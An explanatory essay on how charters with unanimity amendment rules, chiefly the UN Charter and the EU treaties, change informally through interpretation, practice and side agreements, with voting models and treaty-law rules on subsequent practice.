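# Unanimity amendment rules and informal constitutional change

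## What counts as changing a charter without amending it

A charter is the founding text of a body with several members. It creates the body's organs, gives them powers and sets their voting rules. When the members are states, the charter is a treaty. Some charters can be amended only if every member, or every privileged member, agrees, and their texts rarely change. The rules that members follow in practice can still change a great deal. Lawyers call this informal constitutional change.

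Article 27 of the UN Charter (*Chapter V*) is a standard example. It requires Security Council decisions on non-procedural matters to have nine affirmative votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A reader of that text alone would probably conclude that all five must vote yes. But the Council treats a resolution as adopted even when one of the five abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971).

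The text, the rule and the conduct differ in this case. The text is the printed sentence about concurring votes. The rule is what the members take that sentence to require, which today is only that no permanent member votes against. The conduct is what the delegations do when they vote. Permanent members were already abstaining before the Court gave its opinion. An early United Nations survey of Article 27 lists cases in an annex where they abstained even though the article's one express provision for abstaining, which concerns parties to a dispute, did not apply.

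In 1911 the sociologist Max Weber distinguished between a rule and conduct, in remarks that appear in English in *Weimar*, Jacobson and Schlink's collection of German writing on the law of the state. One can ask how a judge would have to apply a clause in a civil code to decide correctly. One can also ask how likely courts are to back a claim under the clause, which depends on many circumstances, including, Weber remarked, whether the judge had drunk a lot that morning. The second answer can change while the first stays the same. The two questions are more closely related for a charter than for a civil code, because often no court has the final say, and the correct reading is then largely the one the members accept.

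### Amendment, informal change and drift

A formal amendment changes a charter's text by the procedure that the charter lays down. One such amendment raised the number of affirmative votes required by Article 27 from seven to nine, according to a United Nations note on the Charter's amendments. When the members made that change in 1965, they left the phrase about concurring votes in the same sentence alone, although its application had already changed without an amendment, as abstentions by permanent members had long been routine.

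An informal change alters the rules that members take a charter to impose but leaves the text the same. Drift is informal change that builds up from many small acts without anyone deciding on it. Much informal change is not drift, as when a court alters a rule in a single judgment or governments agree on a new reading.

A charter can change without amendment mainly through interpretation, practice and side agreements. Interpretation gives the existing words a new meaning, as happened to "peace" in Article 39 of the UN Charter, the provision that opens the way to sanctions and military force. Kleinlein (2018), in *Matters of Interpretation*, lists it among his examples of norms whose meaning has shifted. Practice changes a rule through what members and organs repeatedly do, as with abstentions. Side agreements let some or all members achieve outside the charter what they could not put into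 it. In 2012, after the United Kingdom refused a budget-discipline amendment to the EU treaties, twenty-five of the twenty-seven member governments signed a separate treaty.

Side agreements fit the definition of informal change less neatly than the other two. The charter may mean the same as before, and a member that stays out keeps its old position under it, but the obligations among those who signed change. The law of treaties has long recognized something similar. Kleinlein explains that an amendment, in the technical sense, is an agreement to alter a treaty for all the parties, while a "modification" alters it only between some of them.

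### Where the idea comes from

Georg Jellinek, a German scholar of public law, drew the basic distinction between constitutional amendment and constitutional transformation in a 1906 treatise. He defined amendment as a deliberate change to the text. Transformation leaves the text formally unchanged and arises from facts that need not involve any intention to change the constitution, or even awareness of doing so. The concept therefore covers deliberate reinterpretation as well as drift.

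Jellinek thought that entrenchment, the practice of making some rules harder to change than ordinary ones, had disappointed the people who relied on it. In the excerpts that Jacobson and Schlink print, he explains that entrenchment protects against changes that anyone can see. A legislature that wants to replace a restricted right to vote with a general one has to use the amendment procedure. But many constitutional provisions are vague. Legislators give them firm meaning when they pass ordinary laws under them, and governments, parliaments and courts do the same when they apply them. As a result, the next generation accepts as constitutional things that the previous one considered unconstitutional, even though the text has not changed.

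Jellinek's main example was the United States, which by his count had adopted only three amendments in a century, all consequences of the Civil War. He attributed this stability to the doctrine of "implied powers", under which Congress finds in the constitution a power that the text does not state, and judges then confirm it. Judges seldom refused, and the Supreme Court held an act of Congress unconstitutional in only twenty-one cases between 1789 and 1889. One country's history cannot settle whether a constitution that is hard to amend leads to more interpretation of this kind.

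He also made a much stronger claim, that legal rules cannot control how power is distributed in a state. The abstention case suggests that this is too strong. If it were true without qualification, the accepted rule would only describe conduct and would not be worth studying separately. But a permanent member that wants to stop a resolution votes no because it knows that abstaining will not stop it. Power explains why those five states have the privilege, but the accepted rule still affects what their delegations do.

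Julian Arato (2013) extends the distinction to international organizations in *A Theory of Informal Constitutional Change in International Organizations*. He starts from a contrast borrowed from the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. An organization's formal constitution is its founding treaty, and its material constitution is the whole set of top-level norms that determine how it makes, executes, interprets, reviews and strikes down its other norms. The treaty only ever supplies part of that set. Formal amendment, which usually takes unanimity in international organizations, changes the treaty, while transformation changes the material constitution and leaves the treaty intact. Arato sees no analytical reason to expect transformation to bring smaller changes than amendment.

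Two of Arato's examples concern human rights courts. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* the European Court of Human Rights disregarded a limit that Turkey had placed on its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In *Ivcher Bronstein v. Peru* the Inter-American Court refused to recognize Peru's withdrawal from its jurisdiction over disputes. Neither court announced that it was changing anything. Arato argues that this is typical, and that it is hard to dispute on legal grounds because when a court has final authority over what a treaty means, its reading is the meaning, however radical. The change becomes visible only when one asks the political question of who has gained power and over whom. In a longer article, *Treaty Interpretation and Constitutional Transformation* (2012), Arato compares three judicial bodies and concludes that the International Court of Justice and the European Court of Human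 Rights transformed their organizations by interpretation, while the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization kept to a strict approach.

Arato identifies a transformation by its effect on the constitutional order, not by the procedure, so a bold judgment can count as one on the day the court hands it down. But if the members go on contesting the power the court has asserted, it is unclear whether the rule has changed or whether the court and the members merely disagree about it. The definition therefore has to include acceptance in some form.

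### What informal change is not

Acceptance also separates informal change from breach. A breach departs from a rule that the members still consider to be in force, often including the member that broke it. A government accused of breaking a rule will typically deny the facts or claim an exception, and either way it treats the rule as still in force.

The boundary can move over time, however. In customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it, a violation is also a precedent, and Kleinlein describes how a fairly small number of defections can accumulate until the rule breaks down. A written charter is harder to change this way because members can keep pointing to its text. But Jellinek argued that even a written constitution may be transformed if a chamber consistently repeats an unconstitutional resolution that nobody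 has the power to review. An observer therefore can't tell whether a rule has changed by counting violations. The other members' reactions are better evidence, but they need careful interpretation because governments sometimes keep quiet about a breach to avoid the consequences of protesting, rather than because they accept it.

Long disuse of a provision is not enough to count as informal change. Article 7 of the United Nations Charter still lists the Trusteeship Council as a principal organ, although the Council suspended its work in 1994 when the last trust territory, Palau, became independent. The members have no occasion to use the provisions on the Council, but they did not conclude that those provisions had lost their force, and the Council could meet again. Desuetude is the stronger condition in which a rule loses its force through long disuse though it still stands in the text. Jellinek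 described an extreme form, in which a constitution slowly dies as its institutions lose so much value that no one wants to serve them any more. Some scholars treat desuetude as a way of amending. Richard Albert's contribution to the *Symposium on Comparative Constitutional Law* (2014), for example, is titled *Constitutional Amendment by Constitutional Desuetude*. Desuetude involves a change in the accepted rule, so it is reasonable to count it as informal change if there is evidence that members regard the rule as dead.

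Finally, a rule can stay the same while its effects change because the world has changed. The UN's General Assembly decides important questions by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. That meant 34 votes if all 51 original members voted, and it means 129 if all 193 of today's members do. Former colonies now far outnumber their former rulers, so different states can win under the same rule. The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Kathleen Thelen use "drift" in this narrower sense, for rules whose impact shifts because their surroundings do. The usual example is a minimum wage that the legislature leaves unchanged while prices rise. Drift of this kind can matter as much as any reinterpretation, but it is not informal change, because everyone still reads the rule as they did before.

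### The bodies in question

The UN and the EU are the two main cases among states. The UN Charter sets up a General Assembly of all the members and a fifteen-seat Security Council. Amending it requires ratification (a state's final consent, given by its own constitutional procedure) by two-thirds of the members, including all of the Council's five permanent members. The EU rests on two main treaties, which its twenty-seven member states can ordinarily amend only if all of them ratify. The International Court of Justice, in a passage that Armingeon and colleagues quote, described the character of such treaties as "conventional and at the same time institutional", meaning that each is both a bargain among states and the constitution of a body with its own organs. Someone who stresses the bargain will look for the members' consent before agreeing that a rule has changed, while someone who stresses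 the institution will give more weight to what its organs do.

The EU's own court took the institutional view early and went further. In 1964 it held that the treaty founding the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, had created "its own legal system", unlike ordinary international treaties. The Italian casebook *I giudici come regolatori dei rapporti tra ordini giuridici statali* (2010) reproduces the passage. National courts have to follow the EU court's interpretation of the treaties. The UN has no equivalent, since the International Court of Justice's advisory opinions on the Charter's meaning are not binding.

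An agent charter is a written set of higher-order rules that binds several AI agents and states how the rules themselves may change. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by sending messages, using tools or casting votes. Higher-order rules are rules about other rules, such as who may propose one, how many must agree, and who settles a dispute over its meaning. A clause requiring four out of five agents to approve any new instruction could belong to a charter, but an instruction to answer in French is not a charter. A document that a company writes to shape the character of a single model is not an agent charter either, because it does not bind a group of agents to one another. The charter's text and the agents' conduct are easy to observe, since the text is stored in a file and the conduct is recorded in a log. The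 accepted rule is harder to identify because an agent may carry nothing from one session to the next except what its operators feed back to it. "Acceptance" would therefore have to mean something like a stable pattern of applying a clause in the same way and objecting when another agent does not.

### A test for later cases

According to Kleinlein, informal change is easy to miss because the words stay the same and judges tend to play down their own part in giving them a new meaning. Four questions help to identify it.

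1. Has the text changed? If it has, by the charter's own procedure, the case is one of formal amendment.
2. Has the accepted rule changed? New conduct alone does not show this, and neither do new effects. A ruling that settles a vague term is a doubtful case, since there may have been no shared reading to depart from.
3. Who accepted it? It could be all the members, most of them, only the privileged ones, or just a court or other organ whose view the members have yet to take up.
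4. Could a member still insist on the old rule? If it could, and other members or a court would have to take the claim seriously, the change is incomplete.

The UN Charter's phrase about concurring votes in the Security Council is unchanged, but under the accepted rule a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution. The International Court of Justice found in 1971 that UN members had generally accepted this practice. A permanent member that abstained today and then called the resolution void would not succeed. It would also have little reason to try, because it could have blocked the resolution by voting against it.

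## How unanimity rules block amendment

Abstentions by permanent members of the Security Council stopped counting as vetoes without any change to the text of Article 27 of the UN Charter. Writing that change into the text would have required an amendment under Article 108, which lets any permanent member block an amendment indefinitely.

### The UN procedure

Amending the United Nations Charter under Article 108 takes two steps. Two thirds of the General Assembly's 193 members, or 129, must first vote for the amendment. The same number must then ratify it, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". Once the last necessary ratification arrives, the amendment binds every member, even those that voted against it or never ratified it.

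The UN Charter has a mixed amendment rule that requires unanimity only among the five permanent members of the Security Council, and only at ratification. Any one of the five can block an amendment by refusing to ratify it, while it would take 65 ordinary members to do the same. In the General Assembly, each permanent member has one vote like every other member. A permanent member that votes against an amendment can still ratify it later, since the Charter sets no deadline.

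Article 109 offers a second route, a General Conference of all the members to review the Charter. Two thirds of the Assembly and any nine of the Security Council's fifteen members can call one, so no permanent member can block the call. Each state has one vote at the conference, which can recommend changes by a two-thirds vote. But a recommended change takes effect only when two thirds of the members have ratified it, again including all five permanent members. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, argues for holding a conference but concedes that a permanent member could negotiate for years and then decline to ratify the result.

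The drafters set easier terms for calling a conference in 1955. If none had met by the Assembly's tenth annual session that year, the proposal to call one would go on the agenda automatically, and a simple majority of the Assembly plus any seven Council members could approve it. According to Ryan, the Assembly decided that November that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time". The Security Council agreed a month later, with the Soviet Union voting against, but the members have still not held the conference 71 years later.

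### The EU procedure

Article 48 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* contains an ordinary amendment procedure, a simplified one and a passerelle clause, which lets governments move a subject from unanimous to majority voting without rewriting the treaty. The European Council, where the heads of state or government meet, is in charge. It is separate from the Council, where national ministers vote on laws.

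The ordinary procedure is easy to start. Any member state's government, the European Parliament or the European Commission (the EU's executive) can propose an amendment, and the European Council can agree by a simple majority to examine it. A convention of national parliamentarians, national leaders, and members of the European Parliament and the Commission then adopts a recommendation by consensus, though the European Council can skip this stage for smaller changes if the Parliament consents. A conference of governments must then settle the amendments "by common accord", and they enter into force only when every member state has ratified them.

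Each member state's government must accept an amendment, and the state must then ratify it under its own constitution. That may require votes in two chambers, a special majority or a referendum, and the amendment may also face a challenge in a constitutional court. A government can therefore sign in good faith and still fail to secure ratification. Under Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union, if four fifths of the member states have ratified two years after signature and others have had difficulty doing so, the matter goes to the European Council, which still cannot bring the amendment into force without the remaining states.

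The simplified procedure covers the EU's internal policies, such as the single market and agriculture. It saves time by skipping the convention and the conference, but just as many states must consent. The European Council must decide unanimously, and every member state must then approve the decision under its own constitution. The procedure can't be used to give the EU new powers.

The passerelle clause goes furthest in removing the need for national ratification. Where the treaties require the Council to act unanimously, the European Council may authorize it to act by qualified majority, which normally means 55% of the member states with 65% of the EU's population. A passerelle decision would change the voting rule without changing the text, leaving the word "unanimously" in the treaty but ending its effect. The European Council must agree unanimously, the European Parliament must consent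 by a majority of all its members, and any national parliament can block the decision by objecting within six months.

The general passerelle clause doesn't apply to military or defence decisions. Article 353 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also excludes the EU's revenue, its multi-year budget, the clause that lets it supplement its own powers, and the voting rules for penalizing a member that breaches its values, as former member of the European Parliament Andrew Duff notes in *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Foreign policy has a separate passerelle clause, but PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Europe beyond unanimity on security* notes that using it also requires unanimity.

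### Why members accept such a rule

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard account of how to choose a voting rule in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Let N be the number of members in a group and K the number who must agree before it can act. External costs, C(K), are what a member expects to lose from decisions others make against its wishes. They fall as K rises and reach zero when K equals N, because every member then has a veto. Decision costs, D(K), are the time and concessions needed to reach agreement, and they rise with K. The best rule is the value of K that minimizes C(K) + D(K).

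The effort needed to reach agreement rises steeply as the number of required votes approaches the number of members. Suppose that an amendment would bring each of 27 members a gain worth 10, or 270 in total. If 26 votes are enough, the others can ignore one member that demands extra payment. If all 27 are required, every member knows that the others can't proceed without it. When each holds out for 11, their demands total 297, which is more than the 270 available, and the amendment fails although all of them would have gained from it.

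Buchanan and Tullock expected people to choose stricter rules for decisions where being outvoted could hurt most. That fits the EU fairly well. A qualified majority can pass many ordinary laws, since the Council has to pass a lot of them and one bad law usually does limited harm. An amendment can transfer a power permanently, so governments accept spending much more time and effort to reach agreement in order to avoid being outvoted.

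Linn Selle writes in *The Art of the Package Deal* (Internationale Politik Quarterly, 2026) that all EU leaders acknowledge that the current rules cause dysfunction, yet most member states are quite happy to have a veto as a last resort. She cites Manuel Müller's reply that majority voting strengthens small states, because they need an EU that can act, while inaction favours large states.

Müller's point exposes a weakness in the model. Buchanan and Tullock's external costs come from decisions that a group makes, but a member can also suffer when the group fails to act. The political scientist Douglas Rae made this objection in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975). Under unanimity, anyone who prefers the status quo can block a change that another member badly needs, so the external cost is zero only for members who are content with the status quo.

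### Which changes can get through

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In a hypothetical case, each EU member has a favorite point on a line from 0 (no majority voting) to 10 (majority voting on everything) and always prefers an outcome nearer to that point. The most reluctant member is at 2, the keenest is at 9, and the existing rule is at 4.

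If 27 members have preferred positions ranging from 2 to 9 on a scale, and each wants the rule as close as possible to its own position, unanimity blocks any change to a rule set at 4. The member at 2 will refuse a move to 5, and the member at 9 will refuse a move to 3. For the same reason, a rule anywhere between 2 and 9 cannot be changed, whatever the other 25 members prefer. If the existing rule stood at 1, all 27 would gain from a move to 2, and the member at 2 would accept any increase that stopped short of 3.

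Adding a member can widen the frozen interval or leave it unchanged, but can never narrow it. In a reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) similarly warns that unanimity will be even harder to reach in a larger EU. A lower threshold shrinks the interval. If 22 of the 27 members had to agree (just over four fifths), the five most extreme members at either end could no longer block a change on their own, and the rule would be stuck only when it lay between the sixth member from the bottom and the sixth from the top.

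Under the UN Charter, the interval in which no amendment can pass covers at least the full range of positions held by the five permanent members. One ordinary member with more extreme views can't extend it, but 65 such members together could. A single permanent member that likes the veto as it stands can therefore block limits on it, even if the five disagree about nearly everything else.

### The odds of 27 consents

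An amendment can also be likely to fail even when each member is likely to agree. If each of n members agrees with probability p, independently of the rest, all n agree with probability pⁿ. With 27 members, that probability is about 25% when p is 95% and about 76% when p is 99%. For an even chance of unanimity, p has to be about 97.5%.

If each state had an independent 95% chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimity would be about 74% for the original six members of the European Economic Community and 77% for the UN's five permanent members. For 27 states, the chance falls to about 6% if signature and ratification are separate hurdles, each with a 95% chance of being cleared. By contrast, the chance that at least 22 of 27 states agree at 95% each is above 99%, so most of the difficulty comes from needing the last few members.

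The 25% estimate assumes that the 27 governments decide independently, which is plainly false, since they share interests, watch each other and face the same crises. If the same circumstances made them all agree or refuse together, the chance of unanimity would be 95%. If their interests conflicted so that at least one always had a reason to refuse, the chance could fall to zero, even if each government was still 95% likely to agree.

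Governments also bundle issues. For example, two members might be negotiating two issues, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One member wants 0 on both and the other wants 1 on both, while the existing rules stand at 1 on the first issue and 0 on the second. Neither issue can move alone, because one member already has exactly what it wants on each. But a package that sets both at one half brings the result closer to what each member wants, assuming they care about the two issues equally. Much of EU treaty negotiation looks like this, and such bundling is a serious limit on Tsebelis's result for a single line.

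Side payments can also secure agreement, as when Spain obtained a fund for poorer members as part of the Maastricht bargain. Pressure can turn a holdout's refusal into acceptance, as can a concession offered before a second vote. Duff recounts on Verfassungsblog that Ireland agreed to repeat its referendum on the Lisbon Treaty on condition that a planned cut in the number of commissioners be blocked. The other governments may also go ahead without the holdout in a separate treaty, as twenty-five did in 2012.

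The probability of consent also depends on the negotiators, who water down a text until they expect everyone to accept it, and drop it if they can't make it acceptable. A high success rate among signed treaties would therefore be little guide to how many useful amendments were never signed.

### What the UN has amended

UN members have adopted amendments to the Charter three times, in 1963, 1965 and 1971. The 1963 amendments are the most revealing because the permanent members looked unlikely to accept them.

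By December 1963 the UN had grown from 51 members to 113, largely through decolonization, and the new members wanted more seats. The General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven seats to fifteen and the Economic and Social Council from eighteen to 27. Schwelb (1965), in *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, records 97 votes for the first change and 96 for the second, when 76 were needed. France and the Soviet bloc voted against both, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. China, whose seat the government in Taipei then held, voted for the larger Security Council but abstained on the Economic and Social Council, so none of the five permanent members voted for that second change.

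All five permanent members nevertheless ratified the amendments within two years. The United States ratified last, on 31 August 1965, and the amendments took effect that day. The members' reasons seem to have differed. The foreign affairs rapporteur in the French National Assembly argued that a more representative Security Council would regain its prestige and counterbalance a General Assembly that had become too important. The American ambassador told senators that the United States would be no more likely to need its veto in the larger Council. The Soviet Union's reasons are less clear, and the US Secretary of State told the Senate that Moscow had not explained its reversal. Ryan thinks that the weight of the new membership changed the permanent members' calculations. This is plausible, but judging by the French argument, at least one of them also came to see an advantage for itself.

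The 1965 amendment to the UN Charter was a minor update. Calling a review conference still required the votes of any seven Security Council members, a number chosen when the Council had eleven, and the General Assembly raised it to nine. The change took effect in 1968. The special provision for 1955 still has "seven" because that date had already passed.

In 1971 the Assembly adopted another amendment to enlarge the Economic and Social Council, doubling it from twenty-seven seats to fifty-four. According to the United Nations treaty record, China, now represented by the government in Beijing, ratified it in September 1972, France and the Soviet Union on 1 June 1973, and the United Kingdom later that month. The United States was again the last permanent member to ratify, on 24 September 1973, and its ratification brought the amendment into force. Cuba did not ratify until 1976, more than two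 and a half years after the amendment became binding on it.

There have been no amendments to the UN Charter since then. Every successful amendment added seats or adjusted voting numbers to fit, and none reduced the powers of a permanent member. Ryan notes that negotiations on further Security Council reform have gone on since 2009 without agreement on a package.

### What the EU has amended

The EU revised its treaties much more often, at least until 2009. Its member governments signed six major revisions in just over two decades, and five entered into force.

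| Treaty | Signed | In force | Members at signature | Trouble in ratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single European Act | 1986 | 1987 | 12 | An Irish court ruling led to a referendum |
| Maastricht | 1992 | 1993 | 12 | Danish voters said no, then yes after opt-outs |
| Amsterdam | 1997 | 1999 | 15 | No rejection |
| Nice | 2001 | 2003 | 15 | Irish voters said no, then yes |
| Constitutional Treaty | 2004 | Never | 25 | French and Dutch voters said no |
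| Lisbon | 2007 | 2009 | 27 | Irish voters said no, then yes after assurances |

The Lisbon Treaty passed with 27 EU members, so unanimity doesn't make amendment impossible, and the number of members can't fully explain why amendments fail. Most of the visible failures came at the second stage, national ratification. Every government had signed the Constitutional Treaty before French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. Two years later, governments put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty and dropped the constitutional label, and most of them avoided a referendum.

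Since Lisbon the member states have made only small changes to the treaties, apart from the adjustments that came with Croatia's accession in 2013. One protocol temporarily added seats to the European Parliament, and another recorded assurances that Irish voters had received. In 2011 the European Council used the simplified procedure to add a short paragraph about a stability mechanism for countries that use the euro. The paragraph took effect in 2013.

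Attempts at larger reform have produced reports and declarations. Selle lists a Commission White Paper in 2017, a Conference on the Future of Europe that ended in 2022, and a Franco-German working group and the leaders' Granada Declaration in 2023. She concludes that they led nowhere. The Brussels think tank EPC (2025) offers a partial explanation. It argues that Eurosceptics block reform under Article 48 because they oppose deeper integration, while federalists worry that reopening the treaties would lead to regression. On Tsebelis's line, these two groups are at the ends of the frozen interval, and each has some reason to prefer the present text to a negotiation it might lose.

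Two charters are too few to isolate the effect of unanimity itself, which is why scholars also compare amendment difficulty across many constitutions.

### The push for a UN review conference

Campaigners have returned to Article 109 because the permanent members can't veto the calling of a conference to review the UN Charter. The Geneva-based Article 109 Coalition formed in May 2025, according to *Sofía García*, a Diário de Notícias interview with a member of its team. Brazil, India and South Africa had already called for a conference in November 2024. In September 2026 Japan's Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the General Assembly that the Charter should be reviewed, though that is not quite a request for a conference.

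Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter*, an opinion piece that supports the campaign, reports that Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed Article 109 in September 2025 and that Romania has since called for invoking it. It also reports that 148 countries called for UN reform at the Assembly that September. That is more than the 129 votes needed to call a conference, but countries that support reform in general do not necessarily support a conference. Article 109 promised only to put the proposal for a conference on the agenda in 1955 and to make the vote easier, though the piece presents a conference within ten years as a promise that the founders wrote into the Charter.

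Ryan rests his case for a conference on what it could achieve even if the five permanent members refused to ratify anything. Governments could adopt declarations or agree on interpretations of existing articles. They could reaffirm the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain on certain Security Council decisions, which the Council rarely applies, and build on the Assembly's 2022 decision to hold a debate within ten working days of a veto. None of this would amend the Charter, and much of it would be informal change or an attempt at it, so the most realistic argument for the amendment conference is partly an argument for doing without amendment. Ryan also reports that some governments fear a conference would reopen commitments on human rights and gender equality, much as European federalists fear a new treaty negotiation.

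### The push for fewer EU vetoes

In the EU, the immediate pressure to limit vetoes comes from enlargement. Governments that want to admit Montenegro, Ukraine and others doubt that a union of thirty or more members can work with the present vetoes, but few expect to amend the treaties before new members join. Fakhurdinova, Tkachuk and Molotai (2026), in *Future of the European Union*, call treaty amendment a lengthy and unlikely path to more majority voting.

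Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) reported on 1 September that Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden wanted to explore majority voting in foreign policy. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Comisia Europeană pregătește UE pentru o Uniune extinsă cu 30+ membri*, their joint letter asked the EU's foreign policy chief to examine ways of limiting vetoes. It appealed to the members' duty of sincere cooperation and favoured constructive abstention, which lets a dissenting state step aside without blocking the others. It also mentioned the passerelle clause, which needs the agreement of all 27 members. The eleven states would not amount to a qualified majority.

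The Commission published its own package on 6 October. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *European Commission proposes majority voting in EU on sanctions*, it proposed using passerelle clauses for sanctions, tax fraud and fiscal measures in energy policy, along with majority votes on intermediate steps in accession talks. The final decision to admit a state would remain unanimous, as Albanian Daily News' *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union, Proposing Major Changes to Decision-Making* (2026) notes. The package also refers to two safeguards for states that fear being outvoted. An "emergency brake" generally lets a government refer a decision to the leaders when it believes a vital interest is at stake. The Ioannina mechanism lets a minority slightly too small to block a vote ask for more discussion. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, both lower the external costs of majority voting so that reluctant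 members might accept it.

The Commission concluded that the EU could admit more members within the existing treaty framework and accession treaties (The Brussels Times, *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members*), and it did not ask for a new treaty. But diplomats told Euronews that national governments were unlikely to agree (*EU Commission throws down the gauntlet to member states*, 2026).

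The leaders discussed the package at the European Council on 15 October. Europa Press' *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación* reported that they "took note" of it and agreed in general terms that the EU must press ahead with internal reforms. Taking note of a proposal acknowledges it without endorsing it. Deschide.md's *Consiliul European cere reforme pentru extinderea UE și pregătirea instituțiilor europene* reported that they also asked the Council of ministers to examine all parts of the document. The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026) found no sign of a new approach to internal reform in the conclusions.

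### Leaving unanimity takes unanimity

The EU's passerelle clauses allow a move to majority voting without a new treaty. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič told the European Parliament that the EU therefore need not wait for treaty change, according to Agence Europe's *Maroš Šefčovič advocates acting without changing European treaties*. But any government can veto the use of a passerelle, so one that wants to keep its veto over sanctions can block the move. The European Council has never adopted a decision under Article 48's general passerelle.

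Duff's draft on Verfassungsblog would amend the clause so that four fifths of the leaders, representing two thirds of the EU's population, could trigger it with the European Parliament's consent. It would also remove the right of a single national parliament to object. The change would probably work if it were in force, but it requires amending Article 48, which all 27 governments would have to accept and all 27 states would have to ratify. Duff suggests skipping the convention and avoiding referendums, which would shorten the procedure but not reduce the number of states that can refuse.

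Selle points to accession treaties as another route to reform. Each one changes the EU treaties in some respect, so the one under negotiation with Montenegro could also change how the EU calculates a qualified majority or phase out some vetoes. All existing members must still agree to and ratify an accession treaty, but a government keen on enlargement might accept a voting reform in the package that it would refuse as a separate proposal. A dispute over voting could then delay Montenegro's accession.

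EU members have unanimously given up vetoes before, in each of the five treaty revisions from the Single European Act to Lisbon. In December 2004 ministers also used an earlier passerelle clause to move most measures on borders, asylum and irregular migration to majority voting. The Brussels Times opinion piece *Unlock the veto deadlock to secure Europe’s enlargement* claims that every previous wave of enlargement followed a shift towards majority voting. This is an overstatement, since Spain and Portugal joined in January 1986, weeks before governments signed the Single European Act, but enlargement and shifts towards majority voting have often gone together.

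Buchanan and Tullock's theory suggests that such agreements are possible when people are choosing a rule for many future decisions and don't know on which of them they will be in the minority. They may then all prefer a rule under which each will sometimes lose. Agreement becomes harder once members can foresee who will lose. A government with low taxes can foresee that it would probably be outvoted on tax under majority voting, and a government close to Moscow can foresee the same on sanctions.

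An election can remove an obstacle to unanimity for a while. As Hungary's Prime Minister Viktor Orbán was on his way out, PubAffairs Bruxelles urged the EU to activate the foreign policy passerelle, a clause that allows a move to majority voting, before another government took up his veto strategy. Governments would need to agree only once, because neither this clause nor the general one in Article 48 provides for a move back. That permanence makes the opportunity valuable to supporters of majority voting, but it also gives a government that has no objection today a reason to refuse, since it can't know what a later majority will want.

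## When practice counts as interpretation in treaty law

Under a unanimity rule, a government can block an amendment by not ratifying it. Doing nothing is riskier when the other members start applying the existing text in a new way, because under treaty law later conduct can settle what a text means, and a member's silence sometimes counts as agreement.

Suppose ten states around a lake signed a charter in 1950 to set up a council. One clause reads: "The Council may close the lake to vessels for up to thirty days if all members present agree." All ten states must ratify any change to the charter. Over the decades, uncrewed boats appear on the lake, ministers attend by video link, and the Council wants longer closures, but the members never amend the clause. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, the general code for making, interpreting and ending treaties, governs whether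 the clause's meaning has changed.

### The general rule

Article 31 of the convention starts from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. In 1950 the ordinary meaning of the lake charter's terms was easy to state. A "vessel" was a boat with a crew, a member was "present" when its minister was in the room, and "thirty days" needed no explanation.

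Article 31(3) also requires an interpreter to take into account evidence from after the signing. This includes any later agreement between the parties on how to interpret or apply the treaty, under 31(3)(a), and later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation", under 31(3)(b). Article 32 lets an interpreter also consult later practice that does not establish such agreement, for example because only some of the parties took part.

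| Later evidence | What it consists of | Who must agree | Must an interpreter consider it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsequent agreement, 31(3)(a) | An agreement on what the treaty means or how to apply it | All parties | Yes |
| Subsequent practice, 31(3)(b) | Conduct in applying the treaty | All parties, as their conduct shows | Yes |
| Other practice, Article 32 | Conduct in applying the treaty by one or more parties | Nobody else | No, but it may |

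The fullest guide to these provisions is the *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) by the International Law Commission, a body of 34 jurists whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law. The General Assembly's resolution *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) takes note of the thirteen conclusions without making them binding. The conclusions describe interpretation as "a single combined operation", in which agreed practice counts alongside the treaty's text and purpose. An interpreter therefore can't ignore agreed practice just because the words seem clear, but the practice doesn't automatically prevail over the words.

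Under Article 4, the Vienna Convention covers only treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them. It first entered into force in 1980, so it does not itself cover the UN Charter of 1945 or the 1957 treaty founding the European Economic Community. The rules on interpretation in Articles 31 and 32 still apply to both treaties because international courts accept those rules as customary law, which also applies to older treaties.

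### What has to be proved

Someone who relies on Article 31(3)(b) has to show conduct in applying the treaty and that this conduct reveals an agreement about the treaty's meaning. The conduct can come from any branch of a state, including its courts and parliament. The conduct of companies or campaign groups is not practice in this sense, although it can help in assessing what the states did.

The agreement is harder to prove. The parties must share an understanding of the treaty, be aware that they share it, and accept it. Ten governments that act alike for different reasons have not agreed on an interpretation. Parties also take no position on the treaty's meaning if they only suspend a rule for a time or settle on a practical arrangement. If a flood closes the roads around the lake and the ministers meet by video for one season, they have only made a practical arrangement. But if they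 still count distant ministers as "present" years after the roads reopen, and the minutes record those ministers' votes, they have probably taken a position on what "present" means.

If a minister attending by video votes against closing the lake, the lake still closes under the 1950 reading because the vote doesn't count. Under the later reading, the vote counts and the closure fails.

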